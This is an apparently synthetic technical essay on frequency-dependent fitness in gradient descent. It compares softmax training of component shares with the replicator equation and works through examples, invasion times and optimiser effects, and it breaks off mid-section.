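# Can a Worse-Performing Subnetwork Take Over During Training? Frequency-Dependent Fitness in Gradient Descent

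## Components, shares, fitness and performance

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs match a set of examples or earn a high reward. Different parts of the network can push the same output in different directions. A component is any part whose influence on the output researchers can measure separately. It may be an expert (one of several sub-networks whose outputs a larger model combines), a circuit, a single feature, or a conditional policy (a pattern of behaviour that the model follows on certain inputs). During training, some components gain influence and others lose it. When influence takes the form of weights that add up to one, a component can gain influence only if others lose it, and the mathematics that biologists use for competing types in a population applies, at least approximately.

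In a population, a type can spread because it is rare or because it is already common, even if it is not better in general. The corresponding question for neural networks is whether a component that would perform worse alone can grow from a small share, persist, or even displace a better component because its advantage depends on how common it is. The answer depends on what "worse", "grow" and "advantage" mean, so the definitions come first.

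### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

The loss L(w) measures how badly a network with parameters w performs on its training data; lower is better. Where training aims at a high reward, minus the expected reward can serve as the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the rates at which the loss changes with each parameter, and gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, over and over:

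w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Steps are awkward to analyse, so theorists usually replace them with smooth motion,

dw/dt = −η ∇L(w),

and call the result gradient flow. Along gradient flow the loss never rises, which makes it much easier to prove things about than the stepwise original.

A parabola shows where replacing gradient descent with gradient flow fails. Let the loss be ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Gradient flow takes x smoothly to zero for every positive S. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each step. With η = 0.01, a curvature of 50 halves x at each step. A curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so x alternates in sign while shrinking, and a curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so x alternates in sign while growing without limit. Gradient descent diverges when S exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

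Real networks reach the threshold of 2/η. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a Vision Transformer, an image-classifying network, with η = 0.01, and the largest curvature of the loss rose to the threshold at around step 2,900. Gradient descent stayed close to gradient flow until then, but afterwards the parameters oscillated and the two paths separated. The oscillations kept the run from diverging by pushing the network towards regions of lower curvature. The curvature then hovered near 2/η for the rest of training, a regime called the edge of stability.

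Cohen and colleagues proposed an equation for training at the edge of stability, the central flow, which follows the average path through the oscillations and adds a curvature penalty to the gradient of the loss. Their derivation was heuristic, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a limit in which the central flow follows formally from gradient descent. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) connects it to rod flow, a related model that tracks the oscillations with a separate variable. While training is stable, gradient flow remains a good guide to which components gain share. At the edge of stability, a component's gains may depend on curvature as well as loss, so theorems about gradient flow may not apply.

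### Mixtures and softmax shares

The simplest model of competition has a few components with outputs f_1, f_2 and so on, and an overall output that is their weighted average:

f = p_1 f_1 + p_2 f_2 + …

The weight p_i is the share of component i. Shares cannot be negative and must add up to one, and a plain gradient step on the shares could break both rules. Designers get round this by training unrestricted numbers q_i, the logits, and turning them into shares with the softmax function:

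p_i = exp(q_i) / Σ_j exp(q_j)

Two equal logits give shares of one half each. Raising one logit by 2.2 changes the shares to 0.9 and 0.1. The shares depend only on the differences between logits, because p_i/p_j equals exp(q_i − q_j). Softmax gradient flow means gradient flow on the logits.

A mixture can also pick one component at random, with the shares as probabilities, and have that component produce the whole answer. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that behave roughly like this. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions under one of two names. The "Alice" policy answers correctly when the prompt carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B, and the "Bob" policy does the reverse. After fine-tuning, each name appeared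 about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions alone then raised Alice's share to nearly one. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63 and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the underlying questions were identical. Because a policy can do better on the training data and still fail elsewhere, as Alice did, "performance" below refers to performance on the training data.

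The two kinds of mixture also differ in how a component's share affects performance. If the model samples components with probabilities p_i and each has a fixed average reward r_i, the expected reward is Σ p_i r_i, so each unit of extra share for component i contributes r_i regardless of the other shares. If the model averages the components' outputs and the loss applies to the average, errors can cancel, so the value of extra share for one component depends on the other shares.

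### The replicator equation

Biologists describe changing shares with the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived from ordinary exponential growth. Suppose type i has n_i members and grows at rate r_i, so that dn_i/dt = r_i n_i. Its share is p_i = n_i/N, where N is the size of the whole population, which grows at the average rate r̄ = Σ_j p_j r_j. Differentiating the fraction gives dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄). Taylor and Jonker then put the fitness F_i in the place of the growth rate and let it depend on p, the whole list of shares:

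dp_i/dt = p_i [F_i(p) − F̄(p)], where F̄(p) = Σ_j p_j F_j(p)

Each share grows at a relative rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) that the same equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. Their textbook on evolutionary games has a chapter on it, *Replicator dynamics* (1998).

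If a population has 900 individuals of type A and 100 of type B, and in one generation A grows by 10 per cent and B by 40 per cent, the next generation has 990 of A and 140 of B. B's share rises from 0.1 to 140/1,130, or about 0.124. With the replicator equation, the initial growth of B's share can be calculated from shares and fitness alone, without head counts. Average fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13, so B's share starts to grow at 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.13) = 0.027 per generation. The gain over the full generation is 0.024, which is 0.027 divided by 1.13, the factor by which the whole population grew.

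With two types, the equation simplifies to dp/dt = p(1 − p)(F_1 − F_2), where p is the share of type 1. Adding the same amount to both fitnesses does not change dp/dt. A type whose share is exactly zero stays at zero, because the equation only redistributes share among types already present.

For training, let g_i = ∂L/∂p_i be the marginal gradient of component i, the rate at which the loss changes as the component's share increases, and define its fitness as −g_i. A component has above-average fitness when giving it slightly more share would lower the loss faster than average. Barzdukas and colleagues note that ordinary gradient training of softmax logits closely approximates the replicator equation but does not match it exactly.

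### Fitness that depends on the shares

Fitness is frequency-dependent when it changes with the shares. The dependence is negative if a type's fitness rises as its share falls, and positive if its fitness rises as its share grows.

Fitzpatrick, Shook and Izally (2009), in *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders*, produced negative frequency dependence at the edge of a wood in Tennessee. They set out clay salamanders for wild birds to find, some with a stripe along the back and some without, each with half a peanut stuck underneath. For six days, nine in ten models were unstriped. On the seventh day the two forms were equally common, and birds attacked 16 of the 25 unstriped models but only 6 of the 25 striped ones. The experimenters then made nine in ten models striped for six days, and on the next test day birds attacked 11 of 25 unstriped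 models and 19 of 25 striped ones. Over the training days, the stripe itself made no detectable difference to survival. Models were safer when their form had recently been rare. The experiment used one site with at least five blue jays, so it is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is.

The review *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* uses the term "basic rarity" for an advantage that comes only from being rare. The advantage lasts until the type stops being rare.

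Warning colours work the other way round. Chouteau, Arias and Joron, in *Warning signals are under positive frequency-dependent selection in nature*, placed soft model prey with the colour patterns of toxic butterflies at Amazonian sites where some patterns were common and others scarce. A pattern protects its bearer only if the local predators have learned to avoid it, and protection rose steadily with the pattern's local frequency, then levelled off above a threshold. A new pattern therefore gives the least protection when it first appears, and may never become established even if it would work very well once it was.

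Fitzpatrick and colleagues could separate the effect of the shares from the effect of the stripe because they changed the shares without changing the forms. An experimenter can run the same test on a network by freezing the components, setting their shares by hand to several values, and measuring the marginal gradients at each.

### Invading, persisting and fixing

Suppose one component, the resident, holds nearly all the share when a rare one appears. The rare component invades if its share grows from that small value. Under the replicator equation, this happens when its fitness exceeds the resident's while the resident's share is still close to one. A component persists if it keeps a positive share in the long run, and it fixes if its share approaches one.

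A component may be able to invade but not fix, or the reverse. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe three cases for two types whose fitness is a linear function of their shares. In the first, one type drives out the other from any starting mix. In the second, the two settle at a stable mix, so each can invade the other but neither fixes. In the third, the outcome depends on the starting mix. Neither type can invade from a tiny share, but either can fix if its starting share is above a threshold, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call the invasion barrier.

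With finite logits, softmax never gives a component a share of exactly zero or one. A component whose logit is 10 below that of its only rival still has a share of about 0.000045. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, for a mixture of fixed policies, the logits move at a bounded speed, so they stay finite and every share stays positive at every finite time. A declining component therefore never disappears completely in finite time, and it can recover if its fitness improves. "Persists" and "fixes" must therefore refer to the limit as training time goes to infinity. Experiments cannot reach that limit, but they can use a stated cut-off, say one per cent, together with the direction in which the share is moving.

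### Three meanings of "performs worse"

Component B can perform worse than component A in three senses. B can have the higher standalone loss, meaning that the training loss would be higher if B carried all the weight than if A did. B can also do less damage when removed, and removal is the usual way to test whether a part of a trained network matters. Finally, B can have the less favourable marginal gradient, meaning that extra share for B would lower the loss by less, or raise it by more, than extra share for A. Only the marginal gradient enters the training update for the shares.

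Fitness and performance can rank two components differently. Let the target be 0 and the loss the square of the output. Component A always outputs 1 and component B always outputs −2, so alone, A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 4. If A starts with the whole share and B is then given a tenth of it, the output becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.49. The loss falls because B's error has the opposite sign and cancels part of A's.

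The output is f = p_A − 2p_B and the loss is f², so the marginal gradients are g_A = 2f and g_B = −4f. With A alone, f = 1, and fitness is −2 for A and +4 for B. Once B holds a tenth of the share, f = 0.7, and fitness is −1.4 for A and +2.8 for B. B's lead narrows from 6 to 4.2 as B becomes more common, which is negative frequency dependence. Finding where the two shares finally settle requires a separate calculation. Unlike the salamanders, B benefits from correcting A rather than from rarity itself. A rare component that always output 2 instead of −2 would have a fitness of −4 beside A.

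The effect of removing a component depends on whether the remaining shares are rescaled to add up to one. With rescaling, removing B from the mixture of 0.9 A and 0.1 B leaves A alone and raises the loss by 0.51, while removing A leaves B alone and raises it by 3.51. B is again the worse component by this test, as it must be, because removing one of two components is the same as running the other alone. Without rescaling, A is the worse component. Removing B leaves an output of 0.9 and a loss of 0.81, while removing A leaves an output of −0.2 and a loss of 0.04, which is lower than the loss of the intact mixture.

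With three components, removal and standalone loss can rank the components differently even after rescaling. If A is split into two identical copies with a share of 0.3 each and B has the remaining 0.4, the output is −0.2 and the loss is 0.04. Removing B changes the output to 1 and raises the loss to 1. Removing one copy of A does about half as much damage, because the other copy still offsets part of B's error. B is therefore the worst component alone but the most damaging one to lose. Its marginal gradient is still unfavourable, because the mixture already overshoots in B's direction.

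| Mixture | Measure | A (each copy) | B | Worse component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.9, B 0.1 | Standalone loss | 1 | 4 | B |
| A 0.9, B 0.1 | Rise in loss on removal, rescaled | 3.51 | 0.51 | B |
| A 0.9, B 0.1 | Fitness (minus the marginal gradient) | −1.4 | +2.8 | A |
| Two copies of A 0.3 each, B 0.4 | Standalone loss | 1 | 4 | B |
| Two copies of A 0.3 each, B 0.4 | Rise in loss on removal, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.96 | A |
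| Two copies of A 0.3 each, B 0.4 | Fitness (minus the marginal gradient) | +0.4 | −0.8 | B |

Trained networks also contain parts that perform poorly alone but are valuable in combination. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic). These networks arrange the numbers around circles, one for each Fourier frequency, and three to five circles usually survive training. With only one circle kept, the network could not do the task. Its loss was still high with two circles and close to zero with three. Standalone loss would be a poor measure of a circle's worth, since every circle fails alone. The paper also uses the term "fitness", but for a circle's size at the start of training and how fast that size is then changing. In the replicator equation, initial size belongs to the share p_i, not to the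 fitness F_i.

### The question, and what would count as a takeover

"Worse-performing" here means having a higher standalone loss unless stated otherwise, because the other two meanings leave no real question. If "worse" meant a less favourable marginal gradient, the answer in the two-component case would be no by definition, since the component with lower fitness always loses share under the replicator equation. If it meant less damage on removal, nearly every rare component would count as worse, because removing a tiny share changes almost nothing.

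Suppose B has a higher standalone loss than A, and A holds nearly all the share. Under gradient descent, can B's share grow from near zero, stay positive in the long run, or approach one? If any of these happens, is it because B's fitness relative to A's depends on the shares?

A full takeover requires B to start rare and approach a share of one while A, the better component, is still available. If a worse component gains most of the share and later loses it to a better one, the takeover is temporary. If B settles at a stable minority share, the two components coexist, however useful B may be to the mixture. If B wins after starting with a large share, that is a head-start effect, which ecologists call a priority effect. It would show that the order of arrival matters, but a rare component could not benefit from it.

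If components learn while they compete, their standalone losses change during training, and B may overtake A because B has become the better component. To count as a takeover by a worse component, B must therefore also have the higher standalone loss when its share passes A's. For a lasting takeover, B must still have the higher standalone loss at the end of training.

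## How closely softmax weights follow the replicator equation

Gradient descent on a mixture changes the shares only by changing the logits. As a result, the shares of rare components change more slowly than they would under the replicator equation, and when three or more components compete, a share can even move in the opposite direction.

### Where the extra factor comes from

Raising the logit of component i raises its own share at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers the share of every other component j at the rate p_i p_j. The matrix

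J = diag(p) − ppᵀ

collects these rates. Here diag(p) has the shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the entries of ppᵀ are the products p_i p_j. Multiplying a list of numbers v by J subtracts the share-weighted average v̄ from each number and multiplies the result by the component's share:

(Jv)_i = p_i (v_i − v̄)

The right-hand side of the replicator equation already has this form. Since fitness is −g, the equation becomes dp/dt = −Jg.

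Softmax gradient flow uses J twice. The loss depends on the logits only through the shares, so the chain rule gives Jg as its gradient with respect to the logits, and gradient flow moves the logits the opposite way (with the learning rate set to one, as it is from here on):

dq/dt = −Jg

The shares then respond to the moving logits, which brings in J again:

dp/dt = J dq/dt = −J²g

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, account for the two factors in the same way: one differentiates the loss with respect to the logits and the other carries the motion of the logits over to the shares. Written out for a single component with fitness F_i = −g_i, the flow is

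dp_i/dt = p_i [ p_i(F_i − F̄) − Σ_j p_j²(F_j − F̄) ]

The replicator equation has only F_i − F̄ inside the brackets.

The mixture of A (always output 1) and B (always output −2) illustrates the size of the difference. When B's share is 0.1, fitness is −1.4 for A and 2.8 for B, and the average is −0.98. Under the replicator equation, B's share grows at 0.1 × (2.8 + 0.98) = 0.378. Under softmax gradient flow, B's logit rises at 0.378 and A's falls at the same rate. The gap between the logits therefore closes at 0.756, and B's share grows at 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.756, or about 0.068, which is less than a fifth of the replicator rate.

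*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) had already described this gap for softmax policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts the logits of possible actions to raise the expected reward. Under the replicator equation, an action's logit grows by its advantage over the average. Softmax policy gradient multiplies that advantage by the action's current probability, so an action that has become improbable recovers slowly even when it is now the best one available. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), a paper on training language models that write by filling in masked words, derives the same extra factor but still uses the replicator equation as an "idealized simplification" that has an exact solution.

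The two flows have the same rest points but follow different paths between them. Because J is symmetric, J²g is zero exactly when Jg is zero, which happens at the mixes where every component with a positive share has the same fitness.

### Two ways to get the replicator equation exactly

Gradient descent takes the steepest way down, and which way is steepest depends on how one measures the length of a step. Suppose a small change v in the shares has squared length Σ v_i²/p_i. Raising a share from 0.001 to 0.002 then contributes 0.001 to the sum, while raising one from 0.5 to 0.501 contributes only 0.000002. Statisticians call this the Fisher metric and evolutionary theorists call it the Shahshahani metric. The steepest step minimises

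Σ g_i v_i + ½ Σ v_i²/p_i

under the condition that the changes add up to zero. Setting the derivatives to zero gives v_i = −p_i(g_i − c) for some constant c, and the condition forces c to equal the average ḡ. The step is therefore −Jg, which is the replicator equation. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (2014) states the result as a fact about gradients of any smooth function of the shares, and *Constrained Optimization via Constraint-Induced Geometry* (2025) identifies J as the matrix that converts an ordinary gradient into a gradient under this metric.

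Gradient descent with the Fisher metric, called natural gradient descent, can also run on the logits. Hennes and colleagues calculated that the Fisher matrix of a softmax with respect to its logits is J. The natural gradient multiplies the ordinary logit gradient Jg by the inverse of J, which cancels J and leaves dq/dt = −g. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the shares unchanged, so J strictly has no inverse and the cancellation is defined only up to such a shift, which is harmless. Barzdukas and colleagues likewise note that natural gradient ascent on the mixture weights recovers the replicator equation exactly.

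The equivalence holds in only one direction, because the replicator equation is not always a gradient flow (*Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, 2020). It is a gradient flow when the fitnesses are the slopes of a single function, as they are when −g comes from one fixed loss.

A different parametrisation does the same job without any change of metric. Write each share as a square, p_i = u_i², and keep the list u on the unit sphere, so that the squares add up to one. *From the simplex to the sphere* (2021) proposed this substitution as a way to speed up optimisation under constraints. The ordinary gradient with respect to u_i is 2u_i g_i. Removing the part that points off the sphere leaves 2u_i(g_i − ḡ), so gradient flow on the sphere is

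du_i/dt = −2u_i(g_i − ḡ)

and the shares move at

dp_i/dt = 2u_i du_i/dt = −4p_i(g_i − ḡ)

This is the replicator equation at four times the speed. If u is unconstrained, we can set p_i = u_i²/|u|² instead. Gradient flow then keeps the length |u| constant, and the shares follow the same path with 4/|u|² in place of 4. *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient under Hadamard Parameterization* (2023) applies squared parameters to reinforcement learning and shows that the method converges linearly near the optimum, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. Softmax policy gradient with a constant step size does not converge linearly.

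### Two components: the same direction at different speeds

Let one component have share p, the other 1 − p, and let Δ be the first one's fitness minus the second's. The two flows become

replicator: dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

softmax: dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

Both speeds have the same sign as Δ, even when Δ depends on the shares. The three cases that Hofbauer and Sigmund describe for two types therefore also apply to softmax training, with any stable mix or invasion barrier at the same share. The softmax speed is the replicator speed multiplied by 2p(1 − p), which is one half when the shares are equal and close to zero when one component is rare.

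To see what the factor costs, let Δ = 1 and let a component grow from a share of 0.001 to 0.5. Under the replicator equation the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at a steady rate of one, so the time is log 999, or about 6.9. Under the softmax flow the time is the integral of 1/(2p²(1 − p)²), which comes to

½ [ −1/p + 1/(1 − p) + 2 log(p/(1 − p)) ]

evaluated between 0.001 and 0.5. The bracket is zero at 0.5 and about −1,012.8 at 0.001, so the time is about 506. Nearly half of it, 251, passes before the share has reached 0.002, and 452 before it has reached 0.01. The last stretch, from one per cent to fifty, takes only 54.

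| Starting share | Time to reach 0.5, replicator | Time to reach 0.5, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 5,009 |

Each tenfold cut in the starting share adds 2.3 to the replicator time and multiplies the softmax time by about ten. A higher learning rate shortens every softmax time by the same factor, so it cannot remove this dependence on the starting share.

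For two components, Xu and colleagues show that the share at any moment depends only on the starting share and the integral of the advantage Δ over time, whether the advantage came steadily or in bursts. A component that has declined therefore recovers in the time its decline took, provided the new advantage is as large as the old disadvantage. For example, a component with a disadvantage of one takes 506 units of time to fall from 0.5 to 0.001, and another 506 to climb back if the disadvantage becomes an advantage of one. A component that starts at 0.001 with the same advantage also takes 506 units to reach 0.5, even though it never went through a slow decline.

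Near the end of a decline, the losing share shrinks roughly as 1/(2Δt) under the softmax flow, but exponentially under the replicator equation. With two components and a constant Δ, the odds p/(1 − p) under the softmax flow eventually grow in proportion to time. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* is therefore right that higher-scoring options gain weight under either flow, but wrong that the gain is exponential in both. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) proves the matching result for finite steps. Softmax policy gradient converges at most sublinearly (more slowly than by any constant factor per step) for every constant step size, whereas softmax natural policy gradient converges linearly.

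### Why the usual test of invasion fails

Biologists normally decide whether a rare type can invade by calculating the limit of its relative growth rate, (1/p) dp/dt, as its share p approaches zero. The type invades if this limit is positive and dies out if it is negative. For two components under the replicator equation, the limit is Δ, so the test works.

Under the softmax flow, the relative growth rate is 2p(1 − p)²Δ, which tends to zero as p → 0 whatever the value of Δ. The test therefore gives the same result for a component with a huge advantage as for one with a huge disadvantage. The point p = 0 has become a degenerate rest point, where the linear term used by the test is zero and whether the component grows depends on the next term, of order p².

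The remedy for two components is to look at the sign of Δ at small positive shares. If Δ is positive there, the rare component does invade, but its growth is not exponential. From a small share ε it follows

p(t) ≈ ε / (1 − 2Δεt)

for as long as it remains rare. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, while here each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On a plot of the share against training time, such a component looks inert for most of the run and then rises abruptly. An observer who stopped early would wrongly conclude that it could not invade.

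Because training time is finite, a component with a constant advantage Δ gets beyond the slow phase in a run of length T only if its starting share is at least about 1/(2ΔT), which is 0.005 for T = 100 and Δ = 1. In practice this cut-off resembles an invasion barrier, since only components that start above it spread. But longer training lowers the cut-off, whereas it would not change a true barrier, below which the rare component has the lower fitness.

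### Three or more components

With more than two components, a rare one's growth also depends on what the others are doing to each other. Let p be the share of the rare component, and let w_k = p_k/(1 − p) be the share that component k has among the rest. Xu and colleagues split the softmax flow exactly into two parts:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)² [ C + p(1 + Σ_k w_k²) Δ ]

Δ is the relative advantage: the average marginal gradient of the other components, weighted by w_k, minus the rare component's own. C is a covariance,

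C = Σ_k w_k² (g_k − ḡ_rest),

where ḡ_rest is that same weighted average. It is positive when the larger of the other components tend to have the less favourable marginal gradients. With only one other component, C is zero and the formula reduces to 2p²(1 − p)²Δ.

The relative advantage Δ is multiplied by an extra factor of p, but the covariance C is not. As p goes to zero, the relative growth rate therefore tends to C, whereas under the replicator equation it would tend to Δ. The usual invasion test no longer gives zero, but its result describes the residents, because C does not contain the rare component's own gradient.

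Softmax gradient flow can shrink the fittest component when the replicator equation would make it grow. Suppose two residents split the share left over by a rare third component 70 to 30, and the fitnesses are 0 for the larger resident, −1 for the smaller and 0.7 for the rare component. The marginal gradients are then 0, 1 and −0.7, so the residents' average is 0.3, Δ = 1 and C = 0.49 × (−0.3) + 0.09 × 0.7 = −0.084. The bracket is −0.084 + 1.58p, which is negative when the rare component's share p is below about 0.053. At a share of 0.01, the rare component grows at a relative rate of 0.99 under the replicator equation but shrinks at a relative rate of 0.067 under softmax gradient flow.

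This happens because a logit's speed depends on its component's share as well as its fitness. The larger resident is fitter than average and common, so its logit rises at 0.20. The rare component is fitter still, but its share is so small that its logit rises at only 0.01, and the gap between the two logits widens.

Softmax gradient flow keeps the sum of the logits constant, which gives a simple way to picture the covariance. A very rare component's logit hardly moves, so its share varies inversely with the total Σ exp(q_k) over the other components. For a fixed sum of logits, that total is smallest when the other logits are equal. A rare component therefore gains share while the residents are becoming more equal and loses it while they are becoming less equal. If two residents go from equal shares to 99 and 1 per cent, every negligible component loses about four fifths of its share, whatever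 its fitness. If the residents return to equal shares, its share grows about fivefold, so a component of below-average fitness can rise for a time even when every reward is fixed.

When two components have equal, above-average fitness, the replicator equation keeps the ratio between their shares constant, but softmax gradient flow shifts it in favour of the larger. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this for fixed policies that tie for the highest reward, showing that any initial difference in their weights keeps growing.

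Ecologists usually run the invasion test with the residents at equilibrium. All residents then have the same marginal gradient, so the covariance is zero and the sign of Δ again determines whether a rare component grows, at the slow p² rate. The covariance matters when the residents are not at equilibrium, which is likely during most of training.

### How long a rare component takes to recover

Xu and colleagues derive a scaling law from the decomposition. If the whole bracket, Γ, stays between two positive multiples of p^α along the entire path from a small share ε up to a fixed threshold, the time to reach the threshold grows as log(1/ε) when α = 0 and as (1/ε)^α when α is positive.

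In the most natural cases, recovery time scales in one of two ways. If the covariance stays positive and bounded away from zero, and is large enough to outweigh any disadvantage in the other term, recovery takes logarithmic time, as it would for a favoured component under the replicator equation. If the covariance is at most a small multiple of p while the relative advantage stays positive, the time grows as 1/ε. The two-component case above, with its 506 units, is an example of this slower recovery.

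Numerical checks of both situations, with four and eight components and a threshold of 0.05, gave recovery times that matched the formulas to within four parts in ten million. This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that ordinary training satisfies the conditions, because the gradients were constructed to satisfy them. The fast case may not last long by itself. A positive covariance means that the larger residents are less fit, and the flow shrinks the less fit residents. With two residents of fixed fitness, the covariance reaches zero when their shares are equal and is negative from then on. Logarithmic recovery would therefore require something to keep disturbing the residents, such as changing data or experts that continue to learn. Without such a disturbance, it is safer to expect the recovery time to scale as 1/ε.

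### Finite steps, momentum, Adam and shared parameters

In actual training the logits move in finite steps, and an optimiser may rescale them. Xu and colleagues give an identity that holds for any optimiser. If each update changes the logits by amounts u_k, the log-odds of component j change by exactly

u_j − log Σ_{k≠j} w_k exp(u_k)

A component whose weight rises from 0.001 to 0.5 must gain 6.9 in log-odds under any method, but methods differ in how much the log-odds increase per step.

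With the natural gradient, taking finite steps causes little departure from the replicator equation. The usual discrete update, entropic mirror ascent, multiplies each share by the exponential of the product of its fitness and the learning rate, then rescales the shares to sum to one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that this update matches a small step along the replicator equation to first order. For ordinary softmax training, the theorem of Liu and colleagues shows that no constant step size can restore linear convergence. They also give an adaptive step size that does restore it, in effect by taking longer steps as the gradients shrink.

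Sampling changes how the extra factor appears. In *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025), sampling an action with probability P and advantage A changes its logit by (1 − P)A and lowers each other action's logit by A times that other action's probability, all multiplied by the learning rate. A rare action therefore gets a nearly full-sized update when the model picks it, but this happens with probability P, so the average update still contains the factor P. A good action with a probability of 0.001 gets a large update only about once every thousand draws, so its actual path will be much more ragged than the smooth curve.

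Momentum adds a running total of past gradients to each step. When gradients change slowly, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 makes the steps about ten times as long. Longer steps would cut the 506 units to roughly 51 without changing how the time grows with 1/ε.

Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks, has a stronger effect. It divides each parameter's update by the recent root-mean-square size of that parameter's gradient. If the logits are free parameters and the gradients are steady and exact, the factor p_i appears in both the gradient and its root-mean-square, so it cancels. Every logit then moves by about one learning rate η per step, up if the component is fitter than average and down if it is less fit. For two components, the log-odds change by about 2η per step, so with η = 0.01 a component's weight takes about 345 steps to rise from 0.001 to 0.5. With the same η and Δ =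 1, plain gradient descent would need about 50,600 steps and the replicator equation about 690.

With more components, this idealised Adam also restores the direction of the replicator equation, since being small no longer makes a component of above-average fitness fall behind. It does not preserve the size of the advantage, so two components that are both above average grow at the same relative rate even if one is much fitter. The cancellation is also weaker when gradients come from a few samples, because a rare component's average gradient is then proportional to p but its root-mean-square gradient is roughly proportional to √p. Its average step therefore still shrinks as √p.

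The analysis so far treats logits as free parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, they are the outputs of a router, a small network that assigns shares separately for each input. Xu and colleagues analyse a router that computes q = Wh + b from a vector of features h. With a single input and ordinary gradient flow, the shares still follow −J²g, but faster by a factor of 1 + |h|². With several inputs, each input's logits also respond to the gradients from every other input, in proportion to one plus the dot product of the two inputs' feature vectors.

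Sharing parameters across inputs can let rare components grow faster. Suppose an expert has a share of 0.001 on one kind of input and 0.5 on another with similar features. Its logit on the first input is then driven mostly by training on the second, where its larger share allows a larger gradient. If the expert does well on the second input, its share on the first can grow in proportion to p instead of p², even if it does badly on the first. If it does badly on the second, its share on the first will shrink just as readily. In a deep network, the features also change during training, which moves the logits even when the router's weights stay the same. For such models, the replicator equation is at best a guide to each input's shares in isolation. Xu and colleagues also used their log-odds identity in a Transformer experiment, which belongs with the evidence on mixture-of-experts models.

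### Building the replicator equation into training

Hennes and colleagues addressed this gap with an algorithm called Neural Replicator Dynamics, or NeuRD. It changes one line of softmax policy gradient so that the update skips the gradient through the softmax and adds each action's advantage directly to its logit. When every action has its own free logit, NeuRD coincides with the discrete replicator equation and with Hedge, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options. When a neural network produces the logits, NeuRD applies the natural gradient at the softmax and the ordinary gradient to everything below it, so it matches the replicator equation exactly only at the output. Because the logits can now diverge, the algorithm stops pushing a logit beyond a set limit, which also keeps every action's probability from becoming vanishingly small.

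"Neural Replicator Dynamics" compares the two updates in games by measuring how much the players could still gain by switching to their best replies. In a version of Leduc poker with a separate set of logits for each situation, the factor p_i was the only difference between the methods, and NeuRD came closer to equilibrium and got there sooner. The paper also trains neural networks on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the bidding game Goofspiel, reversing the sign of all rewards twice during each run and repeating every game from 40 random starts. NeuRD converged faster in all three games and finished nearer to equilibrium. A matching-pennies test isolates the same weakness of softmax training. These are small games, chosen to be hard for a method that adapts slowly, but they show that the extra factor affects training in practice.

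Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, imposed replicator dynamics on training. They gave each hidden neuron of a small image classifier a "mass" p_i that multiplies its weights. Gradient descent trained the weights, and a separate replicator-style rule updated the masses. That rule defined fitness as |∂L/∂p_i| minus a small penalty on mass. This differs from fitness as defined here because the absolute value ignores the gradient's sign, so a neuron can have high fitness even when more mass would raise the loss.

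On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the full network reached 98.08 per cent accuracy in single runs with one random seed. Removing the 35 per cent of neurons with the least mass left about 95.5 per cent, and removing half left between 88.3 and 88.6 per cent, depending on which of three update rules had set the masses. Two of the rules gave identical results because their formulas differ only in notation. Every neuron started with a mass of one, and a cut-off of 0.6 at the end removed none of them, so selection had ranked the neurons without driving any close to extinction. Because the replicator rule was written in by hand, the experiment cannot show that gradient descent alone makes neurons compete in this way.

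## Temporary takeover when each component's reward is fixed

Let each component earn a fixed average reward r_i, whatever the shares, as in a mixture that picks one component at random to write the whole answer. The expected reward is r̄ = Σ p_i r_i, and softmax gradient flow moves the logits at

dq_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

The worse component is now the one with the lower reward. Its fitness is the constant r_i, which does not depend on how common the component is. If the components' current shares still affect which one grows, the cause must be the factor p_i in the update that is absent from the replicator equation.

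### How the worst component can grow

In one example, three components have rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.4 and shares of 0.8, 0.2 and almost zero. The average reward, weighted by share, is 0.6. The first component's logit falls at a rate of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, the second's rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the third's hardly moves because its share is so small.

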